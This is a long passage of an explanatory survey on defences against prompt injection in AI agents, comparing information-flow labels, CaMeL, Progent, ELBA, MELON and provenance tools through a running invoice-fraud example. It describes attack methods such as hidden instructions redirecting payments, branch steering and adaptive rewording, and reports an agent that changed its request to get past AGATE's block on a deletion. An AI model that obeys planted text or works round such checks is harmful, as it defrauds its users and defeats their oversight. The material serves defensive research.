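Suppose an agent plans to pay an invoice immediately if it contains the word "urgent". The payment then depends on untrusted text, even if the account number comes from the firm's register, so SPA would reject the payment. Costa and colleagues prove FIDES's secrecy guarantee only for explicit flows, because ruling out implicit flows too would block too many useful actions.

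Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4 nano on AgentDojo, and on a version that splits each task into several requests.

| Test | Label checks | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| One request | On | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Several requests | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Several requests | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

(AgentDojo counted two attacks in the last row as successes although SPA had rejected the plans.) Fixing the plan in advance provided nearly all the measured protection. In the single-request test, adding the label checks stopped the four of 949 attacks that still succeeded, all in banking, but cut the number of tasks the agent completed by almost half. However, the attack is mostly an attempt to redirect the agent, and Girrens and Wang acknowledge that it hardly tests poisoned memories. A fixed plan does not stop a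 false account number from being used in a legitimate payment, so a test built around the invoice fraud would probably show a larger benefit from the label checks.

With the checks on, about half of the single-request runs ended in a rejected plan, typically because it passed untrusted output to a tool that required trusted input. Girrens and Wang suggest recovering some of these runs with field-level labels, separate requirements for each argument, and endorsement for a limited purpose. The firm's policy and supplier register use the last two.

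### A dispute about who enforces the rules

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, September 2026) criticised FIDES for leaving all policy enforcement to the language model. If this were true, an attacker who confused the model could also get past the policy, and the labels would offer little more protection than a well-trained model does.

The published FIDES algorithm contradicts the criticism from Shim and colleagues. The code that runs the loop checks each tool call against the policy and stops the call if it fails the check. Kolluri and colleagues had described the same division of work seven months earlier in Prudentia, where the model plans and chooses which variables to open, while the information-flow system determines when a person's approval is needed. Shim and colleagues did not test FIDES, and the FIDES team does not seem to have replied to them directly.

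Shim and colleagues were studying a different problem, in which an outsider gets an agent to reveal private information through an ordinary-looking request. In one of their attacks, the outsider creates a shared page with a blank section for the agent to fill in. FIDES could stop this only if someone had labelled the information as private and listed who may read it. FIDES relies on people to assign the right labels and write the right policies. Shim and colleagues' system, FlowSeal, also has code that intercepts every outgoing message, but it uses a separate language model to judge whether a message reveals a protected record.

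### What a label shows about who wrote an instruction

An untrusted label means only that an outsider's text could have influenced an action. This follows from Denning's definition, in which the join depends on the labels of the inputs, not on the calculation. If a program multiplies a by zero and adds b, the result takes a's label as well as b's, although a cannot affect it. FIDES likewise labels a model's reply untrusted if the history contains an untrusted email, even if the model ignored the email.

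Suppose the firm had no check on account numbers, the £940 payment went through, and the owner now disputes it. A log showing only that the agent's history was untrusted would help little, because an agent that reads email all day has an untrusted history most of the time. FIDES's variables can give better evidence, because the log could show that the account number came from a variable the quarantined model had filled from a particular invoice. This would support the owner's version of events, although the quarantined model might have miscopied the number.

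A trusted label is more conclusive than an untrusted one. If the labels were right and both the decision and the account number were trusted, none of the inputs that FIDES tracked contained an outsider's text. An owner who blamed a prompt injection would have to explain how it reached the agent.

A scheme with only two labels cannot identify who wrote the data. Costa and colleagues describe labels that each list the people who could have written it, and joining labels takes the union of their lists. A payment based on the owner's request and one email would carry two names. If the agent had read forty emails from different senders, a decision based on its whole history could carry 41 names. Each name would also be only as reliable as the system that provided it, so a fraudster who had broken into a supplier's mailbox would appear as the supplier.

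Endorsement can remove evidence of where a value came from. After the register lookup, the account number is labeled T, which no longer shows that it came from an invoice. To be able to investigate a later dispute, the firm would need to log the original label, the check that changed it, and the name of whoever verified the register entry.

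## What do dual-model and capability designs guarantee?

FIDES lets its main model handle untrusted text through variables, without reading it. Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection in 2022, proposed this kind of separation in April 2023, and several designs have since built on it. Their strongest guarantee is that untrusted text cannot change which steps the agent takes. If the owner asks the agent only to pay invoices, hidden text in an invoice cannot make it email the firm's customer list to a stranger, but it may still be able to change where a payment goes.

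### The dual LLM pattern

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) divides an assistant into three parts. A privileged model takes the user's request, plans the actions and can use tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, because it might "go rogue at any moment". A controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools and passes data between the models.

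The privileged model refers to outside data only by name. If the user wants a summary of their latest email, the parts work together like this:

1. The privileged model requests the latest email. The controller fetches it and stores it as `$VAR1`.
2. The privileged model requests a summary of `$VAR1`.
3. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`.
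4. The privileged model tells the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user.

The privileged model sees neither the email nor the summary, so an instruction hidden in the email never reaches it. Willison allowed one exception, in which the controller may pass on the quarantined model's answer if it can check that the answer is one of a fixed set of categories.

Willison called the dual-model solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that let untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection. A malicious summary could also persuade the user to copy private data into an attacker's website. And the privileged model trusts everything in the user's request, including text the user pasted from elsewhere.

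Researchers at Google DeepMind later found another weakness. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues imagine a user who tells an assistant to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to read the meeting notes to find Bob's email address. If an attacker has planted text in the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the assistant sends the document to the attacker. Willison acknowledged the flaw in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025).

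### How CaMeL works

The DeepMind paper proposes a system called CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning"). Its privileged model turns the user's request into a complete program before the agent reads any outside data. An ordinary software interpreter then runs the program. The programs use a restricted form of Python because language models already write Python well.

For the request "Pay this week's invoices", a simplified program might look like this:

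```
emails = search_emails(subject="invoice", since="Monday")
for email in emails:
    bill = ask_quarantined_model(
        "Find the amount and the account number",
        email, answer_format=Bill)
    send_money(amount=bill.amount, account=bill.account)
```

The program calls the quarantined model like any other function. The model must return its output in a fixed format, here called `Bill`, which contains only an amount and an account number.

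CaMeL's interpreter attaches metadata, called a capability, to every value to record where the value came from and who may receive it. A value derived from another inherits its sources, so the account number in `bill` still counts as coming from the email.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues explain in *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, a policy is a Python function that examines the proposed call, its arguments and their capabilities. It then allows or denies the call and gives a reason. The firm's policy for payments could be:

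```
def check_send_money(amount, account):
    if amount.value >= 1000:
        return deny("over the limit")
    if from_owner(account) or account.value in supplier_register:
        return allow("known account")
    return deny("unverified account")
```

Here `from_owner` reads the capability and returns true only if the account number came from the owner's own request. When a policy denies a call, the system can prompt the owner to approve it.

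### Control flow and data flow

Suppose the hidden text in the false invoice contains two instructions, one to email the firm's customer list to an outside address and one to pay the £940 into a new account.

The instruction to email the customer list fails even if the firm has written no policies. The privileged model finished writing the program before the agent opened the invoice, and the program has no step that sends email. The hidden text may control the quarantined model's output, but that output can only be an amount and an account number.

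The instruction to change the account can succeed. The quarantined model returns £940 and the fraudster's account number. Both fit the format, so the program continues to its payment step as planned. If no policy covers account numbers, the interpreter pays the fraudster. The policy above would stop the payment, because the number came from an email and is not in the supplier register.

A program's control flow is the sequence of steps it runs, and its data flow is the movement of values between those steps. The dual LLM pattern protects control flow. CaMeL can also protect data flow, but only where someone has written a policy for it.

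*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines a small formal language for describing agents and proves a noninterference theorem, which gives conditions under which untrusted data cannot affect trusted results. In its CaMeL-style example, an agent takes a recipient's address from an email and sends a message to it. An injection in the email cannot change the message's subject or body, because the program fixes both, but the address remains labelled untrusted.

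The protection of control flow is also limited, because an attacker can do harm using only steps that the privileged model wrote. The firm's program repeats its payment step for every invoice it finds, so a fraudster who sends three invoices triggers three payments. Untrusted text can also decide which branch of a program runs, as the word "urgent" did in the earlier example of an implicit flow. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this attack branch steering. The paper applies CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and shows that fake buttons can lead such an agent into a dangerous branch of its own plan.

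### CaMeL's results

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) summarises the CaMeL paper's results on AgentDojo. With OpenAI's o3, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. No injection succeeded within CaMeL's threat model, the set of attacks it is meant to resist.

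That threat model excludes attacks that affect only text, such as an injection that makes a summary misleading. The CaMeL paper also demonstrates two side channels, which are indirect ways for private data to leak. In one, an attacker triggers an error in the program and learns something from it.

Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, tested CaMeL on 15 open-weight models, 13 of which had 12 billion parameters or fewer. A firm might choose such a model to run on its own computers. Of 13,935 attacks, 20 succeeded, 17 of them on a single model. But when nobody was attacking, CaMeL completed 24.9% of tasks, compared with 59.4% for an undefended agent, and used more than three times as many tokens. Many of the programs did not run, and on one model 68% of attempts ended without a working program.

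These failures waste the firm's time and money but do not help a fraudster. If the privileged model writes a bad program, the invoice usually goes unpaid.

### Two meanings of "capability"

The word "capability" is much older than CaMeL. In classical computer security, it means an unforgeable reference that identifies a thing and carries the right to use it. A program without a capability for a file cannot open the file, even if it knows the file's name.

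A capability design would have prevented the accident in Hardy's story of the confused deputy. The user would have had to hand over a capability for the output file, and nobody would have given the user one for the billing records.

A CaMeL capability describes a value's history and permitted readers. It does not grant a right to use the value, because a separate policy decides what the program may do with it. CaMeL can therefore attach an accurate capability to the fraudster's account number and still send money to that account if the policy allows it.

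The firm could create a classical capability for paying each verified supplier. The payment tool would accept only these capabilities, not typed account numbers. A false invoice might still make the agent pay the wrong supplier, but it could not make the agent pay a new account.

### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. They recommend building more limited agents instead. Once an agent has read untrusted text, they argue, it should be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful effects. They describe six ways to work towards this:

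| Pattern | How it works | What hidden text in an invoice could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, but the model cannot read invoices |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes a list of tool calls before it reads any outside data | Change the account number or amount |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get a false invoice accepted as a real one |
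| Dual LLM | The privileged model handles outside data only by name | Change the account number or amount |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change the account number or amount, unless a policy forbids it |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Change the account number or amount, because this pattern guards against injections in the prompt itself |

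Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate map-reduce with an agent that has to find this month's invoices among a user's files and email them to the accounts department. If one model read all the files, instructions hidden in a malicious file could make it send other documents to an attacker. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can still be wrongly included, but it cannot affect how the system treats the other files.

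This works well for sorting invoices. Paying them is harder because the agent needs an account number from somewhere, and a false number has the same format as a real one.

### Progent's rules for tools

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, leave the agent's ordinary loop as it is and put a set of rules between the agent and its tools. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool, depending on the arguments. The firm's rule might be:

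```
allow send_money when amount < 1000 and account in supplier_register
```

Progent uses ordinary code to check every tool call and block any that no rule allows. This makes it easier to add to an existing agent than CaMeL, which requires a new interpreter and a different way of planning.

A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and can propose changes as the agent learns more. If P is the current policy, P′ is the proposed one, and A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, Progent accepts the change automatically only when

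A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The new policy must not allow anything that the old one blocked. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, tests this. Any change that would allow more needs approval.

In Shi and colleagues' example, a user tells an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first the agent may only search for that email. The email requests that a summary of recent messages be posted to Slack, so the model proposes rules that allow reading mail and posting. These rules need approval because they expand the agent's permissions. When the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model restricts posting to that name, and Progent accepts this change automatically.

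Automatic restriction could backfire in the invoice case. Suppose the first policy allows payments below £1,000 to any account. After the agent reads the false invoice, the model might restrict payments to the account on it. The solver would correctly find that the new policy allows less than the old one, and Progent would accept it. The agent could then pay only the fraudster. Progent does not record where an argument came from, so the firm's first policy has to limit which accounts the agent can pay.

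Shi and colleagues say that Progent cannot stop attacks that need only the permissions required for the user's task. On AgentDojo, where most attackers want an action separate from the user's task, Progent reduced the attack success rate with GPT-4o from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the test approved every proposed policy change. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded.

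Progent did less well in Xu and colleagues' tests, where each model wrote its own policies. Of 13,935 attacks, 676 succeeded, and at least one succeeded on 14 of the 15 models. Within the Qwen3 family, the attack success rate rose from 3.0% on the smallest model to 14.2% on the largest, because larger models followed injections more often and their policies did not make up for it. A mistake in a Progent policy can let an attack through, whereas one in a CaMeL program usually makes the task fail.

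### Language-Based Agent Control

CaMeL's privileged model has to write the whole program before the data is read. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) avoids this by relying on a programming language's type system. Types are a program's categories for data, such as number or text, and a type checker rejects a program that uses the wrong type. In some languages, including Haskell, types also show which outside effects a program may have, such as writing a file or sending a message.

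Their system, ELBA, works in Haskell:

1. The developer specifies which functions the agent may use and what type its program must have.
2. The model writes a program.
3. The type checker examines the program before any of it runs. If it fails, the model receives the error message and tries again.
4. The program runs. It can read some data and then call the model again to write another program based on what it found.

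The new program must also pass the type checker and cannot have more permissions than the program that requested it. Zhou and colleagues prove that any property the language guarantees for ordinary programs also holds for programs that call agents this way.

In one test, records from a computer science bibliography had a special type that only the bibliography's lookup function could create. The agent could sort and select records but could not invent them. It produced no false citations among 925, while an ordinary agent with web search produced 19 among 1,002.

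The firm could do the same with a `VerifiedAccount` type that only the register lookup can create. If the payment function accepts only this type, a program that tries to pay an account number taken from an invoice will fail the type check.

ELBA can also reproduce the dual LLM pattern. The main agent starts a second agent in isolation and receives its answer as a labelled value that it can pass on without reading. Unlike Willison's quarantined model, which has no tools, ELBA's second agent can keep its tools because label checks limit what it may do after it reads untrusted data. For example, it could look up an order in the firm's records while reading an invoice.

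Zhou and colleagues compared ELBA with CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks, using Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4. This table gives the range across the four models when nobody was attacking:

| System | Tasks completed, policies off | Tasks completed, policies on |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 13–17 of 21 | 4–6 of 21 |
| ELBA | 14–18 of 21 | 8–10 of 21 |

With these stronger models, splitting the work between two models seems to reduce performance only slightly, and the policies cause most of the loss. However, the two systems enforced different policies, and one set of 21 tasks is a small sample. ELBA also took about three times as long as CaMeL because it calls the model again as it gets new information.

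### Tests against adaptive attackers

Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks defeated trained defences that had looked strong in static tests. Narisetty and colleagues asked whether defences outside the model would fail in the same way, but they tested only Progent. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, served as the agent and also wrote the policies. They used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo suites and ran the whole study three times.

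Their adaptive attack targeted the part of Progent that depends on a language model. It presented the attacker's action as a routine step the user had already authorised, to try to get the model to add a rule allowing it.

| Suite | Attack success, no defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
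| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent resisted this attack on average, although it never stopped every attempt in banking or Slack. The bigger problem was that it made the agent less useful. Under the standard attack, the agent completed 27.1% of its tasks with Progent on, down from 45.2% without it, and Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls.

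Narisetty and colleagues caution that the low rate could reflect a weak attack, because the milder wording may have made the agent itself less likely to obey. They did not use an automated search for better wording or try an attack that uses only actions the policy already allows, as the invoice fraud does.

Two other tests come closer. Xu and colleagues planted false records that matched the description in the user's request, as a fake invoice might match a real supplier's. Across eight models, this attack succeeded in 49 of 104 attempts with no defence, 32 with Progent and 2 with CaMeL.

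Zhou and colleagues simulated the worst case for ELBA. All four of their models had resisted every standard AgentDojo attack on the Slack tasks, even with policies off, so those attacks revealed nothing about the policies. The researchers therefore changed ELBA so that a second agent that read an injection received the attacker's text as its only instruction. With policies off, between 15% and 42% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With policies on, none of the 735 attacks on each model did. (AgentDojo counted 29 visits to a fixed web address as successes, but the researchers checked these by hand and found no violations.)

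The results support enforcing rules outside the model, provided the rules cover the attack. None of these tests shows that a developer will write such rules.

### The costs, and how the designers reply

Some tasks are hard to plan in advance. The privileged model can write a program from the request "pay this week's invoices", but not from "do whatever Alice's email says". Narisetty and colleagues consider tasks of the second kind the deepest open problem for these defences, because untrusted text has to influence what the agent does.

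Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reply that the problem is smaller than it seems for email and calendar assistants, because their choice of actions should rarely depend on untrusted data. They accept that it is harder for agents that manage files, since one command's result often determines the next. Progent allows such tasks by requesting approval for new permissions, and ELBA allows them by writing new programs under the same rules. For agents that operate a computer's screen, *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) leaves open how a planner that cannot see the data should recover when something unexpected happens.

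Someone also has to write the policies. CaMeL's designers list this among its main limitations. Willison, who has struggled with similar settings despite two decades in application security, doubts that ordinary users will manage it. A policy can also be so strict that it blocks legitimate actions. A sample rule in *CaMeLoT* forbids a payment if untrusted data has influenced the recipient or the amount. This rule would stop the firm's agent from paying invoices, because the amount normally comes from the invoice, which is untrusted.

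Progent has a language model write the rules. Its solver can tell whether a new policy allows more than the old one, but not whether the first policy was right. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that such systems usually have no check that the formal policy matches what the person meant. *CaMeLoT* addresses a narrower problem by checking a CaMeL program against its rules before any tool runs. If the program could break them, *CaMeLoT* shows the privileged model how, so that the model can repair the program.

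CapLite, a system by Xu and colleagues, works out from each tool's description which arguments decide whom or what an action affects, and requires the values of those arguments to appear in the user's request. It does this without asking a model to write rules. No attack succeeded in 13,935 attempts, and CapLite used 18% as many tokens as CaMeL. If the owner wrote "Pay £940 to account 12345678", CapLite could make the payment without further approval. If the owner wrote "Pay this week's invoices", they would have to confirm the amount and account number for every invoice, because the request contains neither.

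Frequent approval requests are another problem. In 2023, Willison predicted that users would "learn to click 'OK' to everything", and CaMeL's designers share the concern. Shi and colleagues reply that only 6% of Progent's policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval. Kolluri and colleagues, whose Prudentia agent also needed fewer approvals, want future approval screens to show more of the information the system has. In the invoice case, the screen could show the owner that the account number came from an email and does not match the supplier's registered account, which would be more useful than a button labelled "Approve £940 payment".

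### What the plan proves about authorship

If CaMeL saves the owner's request, the program and each value's capability, an investigator can trace where the decision to pay invoices and the account number for the disputed £940 each came from. The program shows that the decision came from the owner's request, because the privileged model had seen nothing from the fraudster when it wrote the payment step. The account number's capability shows that it came from an email.

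The first conclusion holds only if the owner wrote the whole request. If the owner had pasted in a paragraph from a stranger's website, CaMeL would have treated it as trusted, and the stranger could have determined part of the plan. The privileged model also reads the tools' descriptions, so whoever writes them must be trustworthy too. Even without outside influence, the model can misunderstand an honest request, for example by writing a program that pays every invoice when the owner wanted only a list of them.

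Progent's records support a weaker conclusion. They can show that the rules allowed the payment, but the agent chose to pay after reading the invoice, so either the owner's request or the hidden text may have led to the call. ELBA's evidence is intermediate in strength, because a later program may depend on data that an earlier one read. An investigator would need the labels as well as the program to know whether an outsider could have influenced a step.

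With CaMeL, the owner could not plausibly blame the hidden text for the agent paying invoices, but could still truthfully say that they never chose the account. A signature on the payment order covers both the payment step, which came from the owner, and the account number, which came from the fraudster.

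## Can an investigator establish which text caused an action?

CaMeL's records can show where a payment came from because the privileged model writes the program before the agent opens any email. An ordinary agent chooses each step after reading everything so far, including the owner's request and the invoice. If its £940 payment goes to a fraudster, an investigator has to work out afterwards which text caused the agent to send it there.

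On one definition, a passage caused a payment if the agent would not have made the same payment without it. An investigator with the right records can test this by removing the passage and running the model again.

### Removing the hidden sentence

Suppose the false invoice shows the real supplier's usual account number, but a hidden sentence tells the agent to pay into a new account. The investigator reconstructs the text the model received just before it paid. They give it to the same model 100 times, with a dummy payment tool so that no money moves, and repeat the test with passages removed. This table shows how many of 100 runs might pay the new account in each of three cases. The numbers are invented for illustration.

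| Passages tested | Nothing removed | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: hidden sentence; B: a note about delivery | 70 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| A: hidden sentence; B: the same instruction in the email | 70 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| A: hidden sentence; B: the owner's request to pay | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The delivery note clearly made no difference, and the hidden sentence did. But even with the sentence present, the agent did not pay the new account in 30 runs. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a single rerun proves little. Zero payments in 100 runs is also compatible with a true payment rate of up to about 3%, at the 95% confidence level.

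Suppose instead that 10 of the 100 runs without the hidden sentence had paid the new account, perhaps because an older email also mentioned it. If these rates are accurate, at most 10 of the 70 payments made with the sentence present would have happened without it. The sentence was therefore necessary for at least 60 of the 70, or about 86%. The investigator still could not tell whether the disputed payment was one of them.

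When the email repeats the hidden instruction, an investigator who removes one passage at a time would wrongly conclude that neither caused the action. The investigator has to remove them in combination. Shapley values, a method from game theory, do this by averaging the effect of adding a passage over every possible order. Here each copy of the instruction would get 35 of the 70 points. However, the number of combinations doubles with each extra passage, so there would be more than a trillion for an agent that had read 40 emails.

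Removing either the owner's request or the hidden sentence stops the payment to the new account, so by this test both caused it. Without the hidden sentence, though, the agent still pays £940 to the supplier's usual account. The request therefore explains why the agent paid, and the hidden sentence explains which account it paid.

### Searching a long text for the cause

An investigator may not know which passage to remove. *TracLLM* (2025) calls the search for the responsible passages "context traceback" and lists investigating prompt injections as one of its uses. Its method makes existing techniques such as Shapley values faster and more accurate on long texts.

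*AttnTrace* (2025) uses a model's internal attention weights and reports significantly better results than earlier traceback methods. But these weights do not directly show what the model would have done without a passage, so it is safer to use them to shortlist passages and then test each one by removing it. Most firms also cannot access the weights, because companies that sell access to their models usually keep the internal calculations private.

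### Testing each action before it happens

Some defences rerun the model automatically before each tool call. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, remove the user's request and keep the outside text. They reason that an agent under the control of an injection will do much the same thing whatever the user asked for. MELON works like this:

1. The agent proposes its next tool call as usual.
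2. The software replaces the user's request with a neutral task that normally needs no tools, and combines all the tool results so far into one text.
3. The model runs on this masked version. The software saves any tool calls it proposes, including those from earlier steps, because the masked run may reach the attacker's task sooner.
4. The software converts the calls from both runs into lists of numbers and measures their similarity. If a proposed call closely matches a saved one, it reports an attack.

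Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo with three models and four kinds of attack. Combined with a defence that adds text to the prompt, it reduced the attack success rate on GPT-4o to 0.32%, while the agent completed 68.72% of its tasks.

MELON tests whether the outside text is enough to produce the action without the user's request. This suits an injection that orders a separate task, such as emailing a customer list, better than it suits the invoice fraud. If the hidden text says only "our bank details have changed", nothing in the masked run calls for a payment, so MELON would probably miss the fraud. A genuine invoice that says "please pay £940 within 30 days" could cause a false alarm.

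He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, do the opposite. They keep the user's request and weaken the outside text, so that it still provides facts but has less power to direct the agent. If p is the probability of a tool call with the original text and p₀ is its probability with an ideally weakened version, they define the text's control effect on that call as

CE = log p − log p₀

If the probabilities were 70% and 10%, the control effect would be about 1.95, using natural logarithms. If weakening the text made no difference, the effect would be 0. Companies that sell access to models often don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard checks whether a similar call appears in one rerun.

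A language model rewrites the outside text for the rerun. It turns code-like structures into ordinary sentences and commands into descriptions, so an order to send a report becomes a statement that the document contains a request to send one. It also weakens claims that an action is necessary. The rerun keeps the agent's earlier actions unchanged, because small differences in planning could otherwise build up and look like the effect of an injection. If the agent uses the same tool in the rerun but with different details, a second language model decides whether the original call still fits the user's request.

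In tests on four models, no static attack succeeded against AttriGuard. Agents defended by it used about twice as many tokens as undefended agents and completed about 3% fewer tasks. Adaptive attacks on Gemini 2.5 succeeded 6.6% of the time against AttriGuard, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% against the other defences tested.

He et al. excluded cases in which the user lets outside content fully determine an important detail. An owner who says "pay the invoices that come in" arguably lets each invoice determine the account number. Rewriting the invoice would also leave the fraudster's number in place as a fact, so the agent could easily use it again in a rerun.

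### Following text through paraphrase and memory

Taint tracking marks untrusted data and follows it through a program. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, adapt it to agents with a system called NeuroTaint, which examines an agent's log after the run. Someone first lists the tools that bring in outside text and the tools that can do harm. For each use of a harmful tool, NeuroTaint then looks for evidence of outside text in the call:

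1. It adds a unique code to text as it arrives, and checks whether the code appears in the call.
2. It looks for shared sequences of characters.
3. It compares the meaning of the text and the call, to catch paraphrases.
4. It repeats this comparison on small pieces of the source, in case one sentence in a long document is responsible.

If none of these finds a match, the outside text may still have influenced the agent's choice of action. NeuroTaint then describes two versions of the history to a language model, one with the outside text and one with a neutral replacement, and has the model predict whether the agent would have made the same call in the second version. This is the counterfactual question from the invoice example, but an investigator who reran the agent would see what it actually does instead of relying on a model's prediction.

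Cai and colleagues built 400 test scenarios from 20 agent frameworks. In 200 of them, outside text was meant to reach or influence a harmful tool. NeuroTaint detected 187 of these and raised 16 false alarms, for a precision of 92.1% and a recall of 93.5%. Most of the 13 misses involved repeated paraphrasing or text that had passed through memory. Most false alarms came from calls that only shared a topic with the outside text, or that contained information the model already had.

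FIDES uses cautious labels that mark any path from untrusted text to a tool as a possible influence. Its precision on the same scenarios was only 50.5%.

The correct answers behind these scores came from what each scenario was designed to show, and nobody confirmed them by removing the text and rerunning the agent. Recall fell to 54.7% when Claude Opus 4.6 replaced GPT-4.1 mini as the agent, partly because the stronger model stopped some attacks before they reached a harmful tool and the scoring still counted these as misses.

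NeuroTaint would probably trace the account number in the £940 payment to the false invoice, just as it would trace the number in a genuine payment to a real invoice. An investigator would learn where the number came from, but would need the supplier's real details to know that it was wrong.

### Graphs of an agent's run

An agent's records are easier to search as a provenance graph, a network showing how the parts of a run depend on one another. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of node: pieces of information, such as a request, a document or a value in a tool call, and events, such as opening an email or making a payment. The edges show how nodes are related, for example that an account number came from a certain PDF.

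Wang and colleagues distinguish text that influences an action from text that supports it. The hidden sentence influenced the £940 payment, but it gave no good reason to believe the supplier had changed banks. A graph that recorded only influence would make a fraudster's sentence and a supplier's genuine notice look alike.

Several recent systems use records of this kind to judge an action before it happens. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph showing where each detail of a tool call came from. A classifier trained on earlier runs then allows the call, blocks it or marks it as unclear. The system checks unclear calls against a list of values the agent has used before and, if necessary, passes them to a language model.

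In one example from Sequeira and colleagues, an email address is a proper recipient in some tasks and the attacker's target in others. A fixed list of permitted addresses cannot separate these cases, but Agent-Sentry can detect that the user never asked the agent to email anyone. The researchers acknowledge that it will not reliably stop a fake invoice that differs from a real one only in the account number.

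AGATE, described by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), checks separately who authorised an action and where its data came from. An approval applies only to the exact details approved, and a document's claim that an action was approved does not count as approval. AGATE also stores fingerprints of short stretches of outside text and checks later tool calls for matches.

This matching let an unauthorized action through and also blocked harmless ones. In one test, a false note in the agent's memory said that the user had approved the permanent deletion of some emails. AGATE blocked the first attempt, but the agent changed the details of its request and the next call reached a simulated deletion tool. AGATE also blocked eight steps across 6 of 11 harmless file-processing tasks. Five of these blocks stopped the agent from legitimately reusing text it had read, and two came from mistaken matches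 between file names.

ProvenanceGuard checks for honest misunderstandings, such as sending Daniel $30 when the user wanted to request $30 from him. In *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, She, Liang and Kang (2026) use a language model to check whether the tool suits the task, whether each detail has a basis in the request or earlier results, and whether another action would fit the request equally well. The fraudster's account number would pass the second check because it appears in the invoice. If the invoice also showed the supplier's usual number, the third check might reveal that two payments were possible.

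*PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same invoice example, in which a user asks an agent to pay account B and the invoice says to pay account C. Under its principle, the user or the operator must authorise the action and its target, but outside text may supply other details, such as the amount. PROVISO labels text by source, compares the proposed action with an alternative, and learns from past outcomes which is better. It does not build a graph or enforce the principle as a rule. An investigator would therefore get a score for each action, but not a path from the account number to its source.

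| System | Test | Protection | Effect on ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Sentry | Its own benchmark | Blocked 96.8% of attacks | Allowed 96.4% of harmless runs |
| Agent-Sentry | AgentDojo and AgentDyn, after training on its own benchmark | Blocked 90.9% of attacks | Allowed 64.4% of harmless runs |
| ProvenanceGuard | Agent-SafetyBench | Missed 2.1% of runs with mistaken actions | No significant rise in needless interruptions |
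| ProvenanceGuard | WorkBench | Missed 18.7% of runs with mistaken actions | Interrupted 13.0% of successful runs |
| PROVISO | AgentDojo | 0.28% of attacks succeeded | Completed 87.63% of tasks without an attack |

Agent-Sentry's second result is more relevant to the invoice agent. Tasks in AgentDojo and AgentDyn often leave every important detail to an outside file, as in "read 'payments.txt' and pay the bill". PROVISO's low attack rate does little to show whether separating text by source is valuable, because in that test the outside text was mixed into the records of the two actions it compared. Yan and colleagues also did not test attacks designed to defeat PROVISO.

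### What the record must keep

An investigator can rerun the agent only if someone has kept enough of the original run. For the invoice payment, the record would need at least the following:

| What to keep | Why it matters | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| The exact text sent to the model, including standing instructions and tool descriptions | The invoice on the owner's screen lacks the hidden sentence | Agent provider |
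| The model's version and settings | Another version may respond differently to the same sentence | Agent provider and model developer |
| Every tool call and result, in order | The rerun has to start from the same point | Agent provider |
| The original email and attachment | They contain details of the sender that the model may not have received | The firm's email provider |
| The rules and approvals in force | They show what the owner had permitted | Owner and agent provider |
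| A signed fingerprint of the whole record | It reveals later changes | Someone other than the agent provider |

The model may be the hardest item to keep. A developer can withdraw an old version, and the firm cannot store a copy of a model it uses only over the internet. If that version is gone, the investigator can test a similar model, but a different result would not show what the original would have done.

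The agent provider holds most of this evidence and may be a party to the dispute, so an independent service should receive the fingerprint when the payment happens. Few developers seem to do anything like this. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on tracing agents and found that they rarely reported records that would reveal tampering.

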